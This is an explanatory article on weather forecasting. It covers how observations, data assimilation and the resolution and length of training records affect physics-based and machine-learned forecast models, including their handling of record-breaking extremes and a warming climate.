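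In the real atmosphere, air flowing in at some heights nearly cancels air flowing out at others, and the large-scale winds are nearly in balance with the pressure. Measurement errors upset this balance. The equations then produce gravity waves, which make the pressure rise and fall quickly around an almost steady value. Richardson took the rate of pressure change at one instant and extended it over six hours. Someone on a pier who saw the water rise 20 cm in a second as a wave came in would, by the same method, forecast a rise of more than 4 km in six hours.

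In *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast*, Lynch repeated the forecast with the original observations and a model as close as possible to Richardson's, and got the same 145 hPa. When he adjusted the starting winds and pressures with a filter that removes fast oscillations, the same equations gave a change of less than 1 hPa in six hours. Numerical instability, in which errors pile up because the time step is too long, is a popular explanation for the failure, but Richardson never went beyond the first step. He blamed errors in the wind data, which is close to Lynch's conclusion. Richardson's observations were too few and too inaccurate, and leaving some of them out would not have helped.

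### What Charney and von Neumann left out

In the late 1940s Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that Richardson's equations were correct but also described fast gravity waves that hardly matter for the weather. Hosni and Vulpiani call those equations "too accurate". Charney and von Neumann used simpler equations that left these waves out, so errors in the starting balance could no longer set them off. The simpler equations also allowed longer time steps, so early computers could do the calculation, and in 1950 their group made the first computer forecasts.

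They had simplified the equations by removing a kind of motion, which also reduced the need for accurate wind measurements. If wind and pressure are in balance, a pressure map is enough to work out the large-scale winds, which Richardson's instruments could not measure accurately enough.

Forecasters later returned to nearly complete equations. Today's physics-based models simulate gravity waves, and data assimilation gives them starting states in which winds and pressures are nearly balanced. The University of Washington slides still describe balancing the starting state as a big problem in assimilation.

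Hosni and Vulpiani's claim is partly right. If a model includes fast motions, errors in its starting state can produce false ones, so with poor data a detailed model can do worse than a simple one. That is a good reason to choose a model's level of detail carefully, as they recommend, but it does not mean that adding observations makes forecasts worse.

### A day per decade

Forecasts have improved steadily since then. According to Bauer and colleagues' 2015 review, the gain was about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. If errors double every two and a half days and nothing else changes, the horizon formula gives the same gain when the starting error falls by about a quarter each decade.

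Models improved too. Dance credits the gains to better assimilation methods and more observations. Dividing the credit exactly is difficult because forecast centres upgrade models, assimilation methods and observations together, and the value of each depends on the others. One partial remedy is to start one centre's model from another centre's initial state. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary of these experiments, errors that vary from case to case mostly come from the initial state, while persistent biases come from the model.

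### Withholding one kind of observation

Forecast centres run data-denial experiments to measure how much a type of observation contributes to their forecasts. A centre runs its assimilation system for several months with all its observations, then again without one type, such as aircraft observations. Each run uses its own earlier forecasts in the next assimilation, so the effect of the missing data builds up as it would in reality. Comparing both sets of forecasts with the actual weather shows the effect at every lead time. The experiments take a lot of computing, so centres usually test only a few broad types of data.

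ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026) describes the first systematic set of such tests on a learned model. ECMWF covered two three-month periods, one in the summer of 2022 and one in the following winter, and withheld four types of data in turn:

- measurements made on the spot by weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys
- microwave readings from satellites
- infrared readings from satellites
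- radio occultation, which measures how the air bends signals from navigation satellites

It then ran both its physics-based model and the AIFS from each set of initial states. Withholding the on-the-spot measurements worsened forecasts most in the Northern Hemisphere, where most such measurements are taken, and withholding the microwave readings worsened them most in the Southern Hemisphere. In each case, the AIFS lost about six hours of skill at day 5.

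Removing the observations from every balloon, aircraft and ground station in the world shortened the forecast range by only six hours. Satellites made up for most of the loss, and the short forecasts carried forward information from earlier observations. Changing the model made more difference. At day 5 the AIFS was ahead of the physics-based model by about half a day in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, a day in the Southern Hemisphere and a day and a half in the tropics. This comparison understates the value of observations as a whole, because each test removed only one type and left the rest in place.

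Withholding observations usually hurt the AIFS more than the physics-based model, and in the tropics the percentage increase in error was up to twice as large. ECMWF gives two likely reasons. The AIFS makes smaller errors of its own, so errors in the starting state account for more of the total. A neural network also works best from starting states like those it was trained on, and withholding the on-the-spot data lowered the average sea-level pressure by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes.

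Because of this dependence on familiar inputs, even more accurate data can seem to make forecasts worse. Before its 2026 upgrade, ECMWF found that the AIFS produced significantly worse forecasts from the new initial states, although these were more accurate than the old ones. The problem went away only after further training on the new states. In tests of a very early version of AI-DOP, the system that forecasts directly from observations, withholding data worsened forecasts by up to a hundred times as much as in the physics-based system.

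### What one more observation is worth

A simple formula shows why a valuable type of observation can cost little to lose. Ingleby (2024), in *Data assimilation diagnostics*, uses it in a training course. Suppose the short forecast of one temperature has a typical error of 1, each thermometer also has a typical error of 1, and all these errors are independent. With n thermometers, the error of the best estimate is

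1/√(1 + n)

The table applies this formula to three thermometers. It uses the horizon formula to convert each reduction in error into extra forecast time, assuming errors double every two and a half days. The last column gives the chance that the new reading brings the estimate closer to the truth, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| Thermometer added | Error before | Error after | Extra forecast time | Chance of improving the estimate |
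|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 0.707 | 30 hours | 65% |
| Tenth | 0.316 | 0.302 | 4 hours | 55% |
| Hundredth | 0.1000 | 0.0995 | 26 minutes | 52% |

The hundredth thermometer is as good as the first, but it adds almost nothing to what the other 99 already supply. Losing it shortens forecast time by 26 minutes. By this rule, cutting today's starting error to a tenth would take roughly a hundred times as many observations. In the twin experiments, a cut of that size added three to five days of forecast time.

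The benefit of adding observations falls more slowly where they are scarce. Ingleby reports that a weather station on an isolated Pacific island improves forecasts more than one in a region with many stations. Pressure readings from drifting buoys help most in the Southern Ocean, where there are few other observations, but only 60% of drifting buoys carry a barometer. Observations from the last three hours of ECMWF's 12-hour assimilation window provide about half of the total benefit, because the model can adjust many variables over the preceding hours to fit them.

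Adding satellite data also brings diminishing but continuing gains. Duncan, Bormann and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising All-sky Assimilation of Microwave Humidity Sounders*, note that recent studies at ECMWF found no sign that forecasts stop improving as more microwave sounders are added, which are satellite instruments that measure temperature and humidity at different heights. The first sounder brought the largest gain, but going from five to seven still improved forecasts measurably.

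### Why nearly half of all observations make the forecast worse

ECMWF uses about 33 million observations a day and cannot rerun months of forecasts without each one. Instead, it and other centres estimate the effect of every observation at once, with a method called forecast sensitivity to observation impact:

1. Run one forecast from the state before the new observations, and another from the state after assimilating them.
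2. Measure the error of both forecasts 24 hours after the observations, combining wind, temperature and pressure into one number. The difference is the effect of all the new observations together.
3. Run a simplified version of the model and the assimilation backwards, to find how much the later error would have changed if each observed value had been slightly different.
4. Multiply this sensitivity by the difference between the observation and the short forecast's value for it.

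Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees higher than the short forecast, and the backward calculation shows that each extra degree reduces the later error by 0.1 units. The reading's score is then −0.2, and a negative score means the reading helped.

Ingleby reports that for every type of data, only 50 to 52% of observations improve ECMWF's 24-hour forecast. Privé, Errico and colleagues found that 50 to 55% did so at the same lead time in simulations at NASA (*Evaluation of adjoint-based observation impacts as a function of forecast length*). So nearly half of all observations make the forecast worse, although together they improve it a great deal.

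When the estimate of current conditions is already good, a new thermometer reading's error is usually larger than the error it is meant to correct. The reading therefore moves the estimate the wrong way almost as often as the right way. Slightly more readings help than hurt, and the benefit adds up over millions of observations.

Lorenc and Marriott (2013), in *Forecast sensitivity to observations in the Met Office Global numerical weather prediction*, used a simplified model to find out why the share of observations that improve the forecast is so low. They identified three causes of about equal weight. The first is error in the observations. The second is that some patterns of error grow much faster than others, so an observation can improve most of the starting state and still worsen a part that matters a day later. The third is error in the later state used to check the forecasts, which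 makes some helpful observations look harmful. They suspect that imperfect knowledge of the short forecast's errors also contributes.

Privé and colleagues treated a detailed two-year model run as the real weather and made artificial observations of it with realistic errors, so they could check forecasts against weather they knew exactly. Forecast centres usually check forecasts against their own later analyses, which contain errors. When Privé and colleagues did the same, the combined effect of the observations on short forecasts looked 50 to 75% larger than it really was. They also found that 30 to 40% of the observations that helped the 48-hour forecast most had harmed the 6-hour forecast.

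These results are evidence against discarding the harmful observations. Some researchers have proposed removing the 10% that look worst after six hours and repeating the assimilation. In the NASA simulations, only 35 to 45% of the observations that looked worst when checked against the analysis were actually among the worst 10%. The others helped short forecasts on average and became slightly harmful only later.

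According to *Observation Impact Metrics In Nwp* (2021), a type of observation usually has a larger effect by these scores than in a data-denial experiment, where a centre withholds it. The scores measure what each type contributes when all the others are present, while in a denial experiment the others can make up for the loss. If 100 thermometers together reduce an error from 1 to 0.10, withholding half of them raises it only to 0.14.

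Scores still help track how a centre's use of its data changes. Microwave readings sensitive to water vapour, cloud and rain provided 6.2% of the total benefit at ECMWF in summer 2006 and 17.6% in April 2023. Much of the increase came from new methods that let ECMWF use the readings in cloudy and rainy areas, where storms develop.

### Correlated errors and thinning

The errors in the thermometer example are independent, but neighbouring satellite readings often share errors, for instance when the forecast model badly represents a cloud that affects them all. Suppose each reading has a typical error of 1, with half of its error variance independent and half shared by all nearby readings. An assimilation system that treats the errors as independent gives the readings too much weight. The table compares the error such a system calculates with its real error and with the error under correct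 weights.

| Readings used | Error the system calculates | Real error | Real error with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

If the system does not account for the error that the readings share, each reading after the third makes the estimate slightly worse. With a hundred readings, the estimate is hardly better than with one, but the system calculates an error seven times too small. It would then give almost no weight to a nearby balloon reading that could have corrected the shared error. With correct weights, each extra reading helps a little, but the error never falls below about 0.58.

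Liu and Rabier (2002) studied how the density of observations affects data assimilation in a one-dimensional model. Later simulations confirmed that when observation errors are correlated and the assimilation system ignores the correlation, adding observations beyond an optimal density makes both the initial state and the forecast worse. When the errors are independent, denser observations generally help.

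Forecast centres thin their satellite data because readings taken close together tend to have similar errors. ECMWF keeps its microwave humidity readings about 78 km apart, according to Duncan and colleagues. Accounting for the correlations between errors would make better use of dense data, but Bhatt (2026) reports that no operational centre yet does this globally for correlations between places, because it would involve inverting an enormous matrix that describes how the errors are related. Bhatt's group is working on methods that need less computation. Until one is ready, launching instruments that take more closely spaced readings may add little to global forecasts.

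### Too many aircraft over Europe

In 2022, ECMWF provided a case in which too much data did harm. The data were Mode-S reports, which come from the signals that aircraft send to air traffic control. Comparing an aircraft's speed through the air with its movement over the ground gives the wind. ECMWF began using these reports over Europe in July 2020, when the pandemic had grounded most flights. Mode-S supplies about 100 times as many reports over Europe as the main older aircraft programme, and ECMWF at first used only about 5% of the Mode-S reports.

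As flights returned, the number of Mode-S wind reports from aircraft rose quickly. In the summer of 2022, ECMWF's short forecasts matched balloon measurements of temperature less closely with these winds than without them. ECMWF's 4D-Var system approaches the best estimate of the atmosphere's state by repeated adjustment, and with so many reports it did not get close enough in the time available. "We were simply using too many of them," said Bruce Ingleby, who found nothing wrong with the reports themselves.

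ECMWF stopped using Mode-S aircraft reports in November 2022 and brought them back a year later with stricter thinning, which divides the air into boxes and uses one report from each. Short-range forecasts of high-level winds over Europe were then up to 8% better than without Mode-S.

In May 2025 ECMWF extended the method to the rest of the world. In trials, the number of aircraft winds it used rose from 691,000 to 1,695,000 a day. ECMWF reports that short forecasts of tropical winds improved by up to about 8%. The effect was largely neutral over Europe, where the system already had Mode-S winds.

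The 2022 episode is much better evidence for Hosni and Vulpiani's claim than Richardson's forecast is, because the forecasts did get worse once the number of reports passed a certain point. But the assimilation method caused the decline, and ECMWF recovered the benefit within a year by using only selected reports. The extra wind reports improved forecasts most where ECMWF had previously had the fewest.

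Even small amounts of poor data can also harm forecasts. In December 2023 a group of Boeing 787s was reporting latitudes with the wrong sign, which placed their measurements in the wrong hemisphere. In October 2025 ECMWF stopped using microwave readings from a new satellite after their bias changed unexpectedly. In November it excluded some satellite wind estimates because they worsened forecasts near the surface.

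### Observations lost in 2020 and 2025

Ingleby (2021), in *Aircraft data and Covid-19*, found that the number of aircraft weather reports fell by about 75% between mid-March and mid-April 2020, during the pandemic, and had recovered to almost half the normal number by July. It was hard to see any loss of forecast skill.

Earlier tests suggested that losing aircraft reports in 2020 should have made forecasts worse. ECMWF (2021) reported that withholding all aircraft data from three months of 2019 made short forecasts in the Northern Hemisphere up to 13% worse for wind and almost 10% worse for temperature near 250 hPa, around the height at which airliners cruise. The effect of the real loss was harder to see for several reasons. A quarter of the reports remained, and by the thermometer rule each was worth more than before. New satellite data and the first Mode-S winds also arrived during 2020.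 Forecast skill also varies enough between months and years to hide a small change. The lack of a visible drop is therefore weak evidence that the missing reports were worthless. The 2019 experiment is better evidence of their value because it changed nothing else.

In early 2025 staff shortages led the US National Weather Service to stop or reduce weather balloon launches at about ten stations. There are about 800 active stations worldwide, according to ECMWF's *Global radiosonde network under pressure*, so the cut affected little more than 1% of them. In January 2026 ECMWF's head, Florian Pappenberger, told the news agency AFP that the centre had seen "no operational impact" so far from announced US cuts, SpaceDaily reported.

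In data-denial experiments, withholding all balloon, aircraft and ground-station observations reduced forecast skill at day 5 by the equivalent of about six hours of lead time. But scores averaged over a hemisphere are a poor test of local effects. Balloons over the Great Plains measure the warm, moist air that feeds the next afternoon's thunderstorms. Losing them could worsen the forecast for one state on one day and hardly change the average.

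## Whether longer or finer training records improve forecasts

Better observations of the present help both learned and physics-based models. A longer or more detailed record matters most to learned models, because they get their rules from it. Finer data can capture the motions where the fastest-growing errors start, which a 31 km grid blurs or misses. But in August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues reported that giving a network more complete data can make its forecasts of the large-scale weather much worse.

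### Networks with and without the fast variables

Their cleanest experiment used Lorenz's two-scale ring, with 8 slow variables and 32 fast ones attached to each, 264 in all. They solved the equations numerically for the equivalent of about 680 years of weather, stored all the variables every 36 simulated minutes, and used 90% of this record for training. Unlike any real weather record, it was complete and had no measurement errors.

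They then trained six forecasting networks of identical design. Three received only the slow variables, much as a reanalysis includes large weather systems but not individual gusts, and three received all 264 variables. In each group, one network forecast in steps of 36 minutes, one in steps of 3 hours and one in steps of 6 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call removing small or fast detail, or whole variables, coarse-graining. They scored every network only on its forecasts of the slow variables, from 100 new starting states.

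The six networks forecast worse as their training data became more complete. The network trained on the coarsest data, slow variables at six-hour steps, forecast best. The one trained on the most complete data, all the variables at 36-minute steps, had errors about seven times as large.

The worst forecaster was the most realistic in other respects. Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured how fast a tiny difference between two runs grows in the slow variables. The table gives their growth rates as doubling times, counting each time unit as five days.

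| System | Time for a tiny error to double |
|---|---|
| The true equations | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, 36-minute steps | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 36-minute steps | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 6-hour steps | 30 hours |

The network learned the real system's fast error growth when given all the variables, but without the fast ones it learned a system in which small errors grow about eight times more slowly.

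Leaving out the fast variables introduces error, since they influence the slow ones. But a network can learn their average effect from examples, because every slow state in the record evolved under their influence. The network then makes a small error at each step, and that error grows slowly. A physics-based model cannot learn this effect directly from data. It needs an explicit formula for the processes its grid is too coarse to resolve. These formulas are a leading source of its errors, so a finer grid usually improves its forecasts. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that gains in large-scale accuracy shrink as the grid gets finer, partly because the newly resolved motions introduce fast-growing errors.

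The doubling times exaggerate the advantage of coarse data because they measure the growth of tiny errors. Larger errors in the slow variables also grow more slowly in the true system.

The experiment also handicapped the networks with complete data. In principle, all 264 variables determine the future exactly, so a perfect network would forecast better with them than without. The actual networks were already much worse after a single step, before errors had time to grow:

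| Length of step | Error in slow variables after one step, trained on slow variables only | Error in slow variables after one step, trained on all variables |
|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0.0056 | 0.038 |
| 3 hours | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| 6 hours | 0.048 | 0.29 |

Training scored all the variables equally, so the 8 slow ones made up only 3% of what the larger networks were trained to predict. A network that received all 264 variables but was trained to predict only the slow ones would be a fairer test of whether the extra information hurts. The result holds for networks of limited accuracy, the only kind available, but does not mean the fast variables contain nothing useful.

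### Nine days or two

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real weather. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, each trained separately on ERA5 at its full resolution. In normal use, the 24-hour network takes as many steps as possible and the others cover the remaining hours. Nobody had reported running the 1-hour network continuously for days.

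When they did so, the 1-hour network's anomaly correlation for the mid-level pressure surface fell to 0.6 after 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. But small differences between runs grew more realistically in the 1-hour network. The smallest grew fastest, first in small features and then in larger ones, as in physics-based models. In the 24-hour network, small differences grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size.

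This agrees with the ring experiment, but a simpler explanation is possible. The 1-hour network needs 48 steps to make a two-day forecast, while the 24-hour network needs only two. Every step adds an error, and the next step starts from that flawed output, which may look unlike anything in the training data. The 1-hour network could fail early because it takes too many steps, regardless of what the data contain.

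Several results help to separate the two explanations. In the ring model, networks with the fast variables did much worse than those without them, even though both took equally long steps, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference. Among the networks with only slow variables, cutting the step from six hours to 36 minutes barely changed how fast small errors grew. The errors of ten 36-minute steps, at 0.0056 each, add up to at most 0.056 if one ignores their growth, which is close to the 0.048 error of a single six-hour step. Taking more steps therefore did little to worsen those networks' forecasts.

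The gap between paired runs of the 1-hour network grew quickly, so the weather it simulates is unstable. This rules out another version of the simple explanation, that the network merely makes the same mistake at every step. Such a mistake would push both runs the same way and leave the gap almost unchanged.

The network may be unstable for the wrong reasons, though. The differences between runs eventually grew larger at the smallest scales than real weather allows, because the network had created detail that ERA5 barely contains. In physics-based models such differences start mainly where it is raining, but in the network they did not. The network also sometimes produced impossible weather near the poles, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues left out latitudes beyond 60 degrees. They call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

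In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) took a network with six-hour steps and finished its training on runs of four steps instead of one. Its errors at longer lead times fell, which suggests that accumulated error matters and that training can reduce it. But the forecast fields also became smoother, as they do in an ensemble average, so the method works partly by removing small detail that coarse data also lack. Beucler and colleagues similarly describe long steps and multi-step training as steadying a forecast but suppressing small features.

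The ring experiments are good evidence that errors grow more slowly in a network that misses fast motions. They do not show how much of Pangu-Weather's drop from 9.3 days to 2.0 has the same cause, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran its existing networks without retraining them. One could test this directly by smoothing the hourly maps in space and time and training a new 1-hour network on them. The fast motions would be the cause if the new network's forecasts stayed useful for much longer, and the number of steps would be the cause if they still failed after two days.

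### Predicting the past

In the same paper, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, predicting the previous day's state from each day's state. Everything else about the training was the same. One backward network, on a 1-degree grid, kept useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forward network kept it for 9.1 days into the future.

Running the equations of the weather backwards should fail almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy detail. If a ripple of temperature along a metal bar fades by a factor of e every minute, then in reverse it grows by that factor every minute. A computer that rounds to one part in 10¹⁶ makes an error that swamps the calculation after about 37 minutes. Finer ripples ruin the calculation sooner because they fade faster. A ripple half as wide fades four times faster, so its error takes only nine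 minutes, and one a tenth as wide takes 22 seconds.

In the chaotic three-variable Lorenz system, errors grow 16 times faster when time runs backwards than when it runs forwards, because the strongest contraction, at a rate of 14.57, becomes the strongest stretching. These errors also push the trajectory off the attractor.

In the two-scale ring, solving the equations backwards gave impossibly large values within a few simulated days. A network trained to predict earlier states also blew up when it used all the variables and the shortest steps, but one that used only the slow variables and six-hour steps gave skilful forecasts of the past. Coarse data leave out the scales where most of the damping happens, so they describe a system that is closer to reversible. The network also learns which earlier state usually came before the present one, rather than solving the equations in reverse, and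 every state in its training data lies on the attractor.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues predicted that if the remaining gap between forward and backward skill measures the friction and mixing still present in the data, it should be widest in the tropics, where storms release the most heat. For winds near the height of the jet stream, the forward network stayed useful 1.9 times as long as the backward one in the tropics and about 1.4 times as long in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. The result was less consistent in PlaSim, the simplified climate model, where the gap in low-level winds was not reliably wider in the tropics. PlaSim also helps to rule out the possibility that backward skill in ERA5 comes from the new observations it receives every 12 hours, which could carry information backwards in ways that fixed rules would not. PlaSim has no observations, and its networks also forecast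 the past.

A network that can run the weather backwards for six days has learned a smoother system than the atmosphere, so its slow error growth is weak evidence that real errors grow slowly. The experiments also weaken the idea that training to minimize average error, which blurs forecasts, is the main reason networks lack the butterfly effect. All the ring networks were trained to minimize squared error, but whether they showed the effect depended on their training data.

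### What the missing detail costs

Coarse data may be better than fine data for forecasting where a low-pressure system will be next week, but for other purposes the user wants to know about the motions that coarse data leave out.

*Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) argues that forecasting a hurricane's strength needs far more detail than global datasets usually provide. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo, off Mexico's Pacific coast, grew within 24 hours from a tropical storm into a Category 5 hurricane with winds of 180 miles per hour. Such changes take place in a small core that a 31 km grid smooths out.

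Finer data can be used to train a separate model instead of the global one. Beucler and colleagues tested forecasts of Typhoon Saola, which formed in 2023. Pangu-Weather and GenCast tracked it realistically for the first few days, but their estimates of its strength were inaccurate, as ERA5's also tend to be. A small second model then estimated the maximum wind from Pangu-Weather's coarse forecast of the storm's surroundings, and recovered much of the missing skill. The coarse forecast therefore contained useful information about the maximum wind, though it could not show it directly. Because the fine data train only the second model in such a system, the fast-growing errors of small motions never enter the global forecast.

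Missing detail may also distort how uncertain a forecast appears. Ensemble forecasts several weeks ahead depend on errors growing at the right rate, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that learned models may get that rate wrong. Chen and colleagues found a related fault in three learned ensembles, AIFS ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. Each had about the right amount of wind energy at every scale but did not transfer energy from small motions to large ones as expected. The partly physics-based NeuralGCM did transfer energy this way. The three learned ensembles still forecast skilfully, so the fault does little harm over ten days.

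A small error in how the system responds could matter much more in climate simulations, which run for decades. Researchers have begun to train networks on the output of very detailed physics-based simulations, but they usually first average it to a grid of about 100 km, and sometimes to daily means. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work on simple systems in which networks that lacked some variables responded wrongly to an outside push. Nobody has shown how serious this problem is for the full climate.

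### Scaling curves and the finite record

Studies of language models fit curves that relate accuracy to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computing used. Two studies from 2026 did this for weather. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five designs on ERA5 from 1979 to 2020 and tested them on 2021. In each case the squared error of a six-hour forecast fell as a power of the amount of data processed:

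squared error = α × D^(−β)

Here D is the amount of data, and a larger β means that the error falls faster as training goes on.

| Model | β | Reduction in squared error for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2 times |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3 times |
| SFNO, a successor to the first FourCastNet | 0.34 | 2.2 times |

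Cutting squared error by a factor of 3.2 cuts the error itself by a factor of about 1.8. If errors double every two and a half days and there were no other sources of error, this would extend a forecast by about two days. The real gain must be smaller, because training does not reduce the error in the initial state.

In these curves, D counts every state the network processes, including repeats, so going through the same 42 years ten times multiplies D by ten. The curves show that longer training helps, and that for a fixed amount of computing it usually helps more than a larger network. They don't measure how much a longer record, with another decade of weather, would help.

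Yu and colleagues also found that two of the designs worked well with a single processing layer, and that wide networks beat deep ones of the same size. They think this suggests that forecasting the weather six hours ahead is close to a linear calculation. This supports the earlier explanation of why 40 years of data can be enough, since a nearly linear rule can be learned from far fewer examples than an arbitrary one.

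Subramanian and colleagues came closer to measuring how much the training record limits forecasts. They trained networks with between 0.7 million and 457 million parameters on about 333,000 hourly states from 1979 to 2016. For each amount of computing C, one combination of network size and training length worked best. The best network size should grow as C^0.58 and the amount of data processed as C^0.43. Errors fell predictably as computing increased over a thousandfold range, and a network with 204 million parameters matched GraphCast after about six hours of training on 32 graphics processors.

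They then used the curve to choose two larger networks and predict their errors. Neither reached the predicted accuracy. The first, with 385 million parameters, had gone through the record about 6 times, and the second, with 1.24 billion, about 14 times. The larger network had begun to fit details of its training years that did not help with other years. Standard measures against this overfitting reduced the mismatch but did not recover the predicted accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the data were too limited in quantity and variety.

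If weather patterns become independent after two days, these 333,000 hourly states contain only about 7,000 independent ones. Each further year adds less than 3%, and spending more can't speed that up. Extending the record back to 1940 would roughly double it, but the added states would be based on far fewer observations.

The most direct test of record length suggests that the older years matter little at present. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compares a version of the AIFS trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2022 with one trained only on 1993 to 2022, nearly a third less data. Their forecasts of the mid-level pressure surface for the second half of 2023 were equally good in the Northern Hemisphere and differed slightly in the Southern. However, both versions were then trained further on 2016 to 2022, which strongly shapes the final model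 and may have hidden the effect of the older years. The test also measured average skill, whereas a long record may be most useful for the rare events it contains.

A short record can also be enough for useful training. The model in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) was trained on only eight years of data. Its first stage of training took 10 to 20% of the steps other models use, probably in part because it had less data. It did worse with 15,000 steps than with 30,000, and increasing the steps to 60,000 brought insignificant gains.

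Adding different data may help more than extending the record further back. Beucler and colleagues report that training Aurora on additional datasets improved many of its forecasts, but poorly matched datasets made some worse. A network trained on another model's output can learn that model's biases along with its weather, so the source of the extra years matters as much as their number.

### Events outside the record

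A long record should help most with events that happen once in decades. No record, however long, contains an example of an event that has never happened. In the FourCastNet cyclone experiments, the model could make up for examples missing from one ocean by learning from another, but not for examples missing from every ocean.

In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues published the first systematic global test of how well learned models forecast record-breaking weather. The models underestimated how often heat and wind records occurred and how intense they were, and ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast did better. The shortfall was largest for heat records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, published in October 2026, disputes the interpretation of this comparison.

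The dispute depends on what a single forecast represents. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. A network trained on squared error forecasts the average, 40, so it never forecasts a new record. Its squared error is always 4. A forecaster who always says 42 has an average squared error of 8, but looks perfect if only record-breaking days are counted. Scoring only those days therefore favours models that forecast too high. It also penalises forecasts of the average, even from a network that modelled the situation well.

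Comparing ensembles avoids this problem because each one gives a probability of a record before the outcome is known. The October study compared two of Google DeepMind's learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over all land areas in 2022. It counted a record whenever the temperature passed the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. For forecasts three days ahead, the learned ensembles' scores were 21 to 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's score by only 14%.

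Between 39 and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the learned models. During the July 2022 heatwave, London's temperature was higher than all the physics-based forecasts, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the learned models still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it.

These numbers depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the same learned models no longer had a consistent advantage, and at some times of day the physics-based ensemble was better. When scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither kind of model had produced, the learned ensembles were better again, though by less. Their Brier scores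 for records were 7 to 10% lower at three days ahead and 16 to 19% lower at three and a half days. About half of the station records were still above every learned forecast.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted single forecasts into the most informative probabilities they could support, then compared them for pressure, temperature, wind and rain. The learned models GraphCast and FuXi usually outperformed ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, including at record thresholds. For events that exceeded local records, *Beyond the record* also found learned ensembles ahead for most of the variables and lead times it examined.

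These results counter the claim that learned models are worse than physics-based ones at forecasting local records, but they do not show that a network can forecast weather unlike any seen on Earth. Most local heat records are broken by only a degree or so, and the same conditions may be ordinary elsewhere. The network failed a harder test, the cyclone experiment, which removed strong storms everywhere from the training data. The October study also covered only one year and a variable that changes smoothly from place to place, so it is unclear whether learned ensembles would do as well with unprecedented rain or cyclones.

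### Old data in a warmer climate

Another drawback of older years is that they come from a cooler climate. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, checked land temperature forecasts from Pangu-Weather and a version of FourCastNet for the five winters from 2020 to 2025. The models' training data was centred on the late 1990s and ended in 2017 for Pangu-Weather and 2015 for FourCastNet.

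FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather both forecast temperatures that were too low, by an average of 0.35 and 0.26 degrees respectively two days ahead. The forecasts looked most like the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's error had grown to 0.45 degrees, but Pangu-Weather's had shrunk to 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of 15 years or more. Starting the forecasts from American analyses rather than ERA5 may also have added some error.

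The pattern of the errors is better evidence. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's hottest tenth of forecasts was 0.91 degrees too cold and Pangu-Weather's was 0.34 degrees too cold, while the coldest tenth showed little bias. In the training data, weather as cold as the coldest tenth of recent winter days was two to three times as common as weather as hot as the hottest tenth. The models seem to shift forecasts of unusual warmth towards the temperatures most common in their training data.

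Forecasters can reduce this bias by training a model further on recent years, as ECMWF does with the AIFS. The ten-day forecast needs only a small correction, because it starts from today's temperatures and has little time to drift. This may also explain why dropping the years before 1993 made so little difference.

Climate models have no recent data for the conditions they must predict. Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, a learned climate model that takes the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, on 1996 to 2010, a period excluded entirely from its training. It too was about 0.35 degrees too cold in winter, with the largest errors where warming had been fastest, so including carbon dioxide as an input was not enough to remove the bias.

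*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) set a common test in which learned models train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and are evaluated on the following decade. Beucler and colleagues report that several models reproduced the main features of the atmosphere and its response to El Niño, but some underestimated the warming trend. The models disagreed with one another when researchers raised the temperature of the whole ocean surface uniformly, which has never happened in the record.
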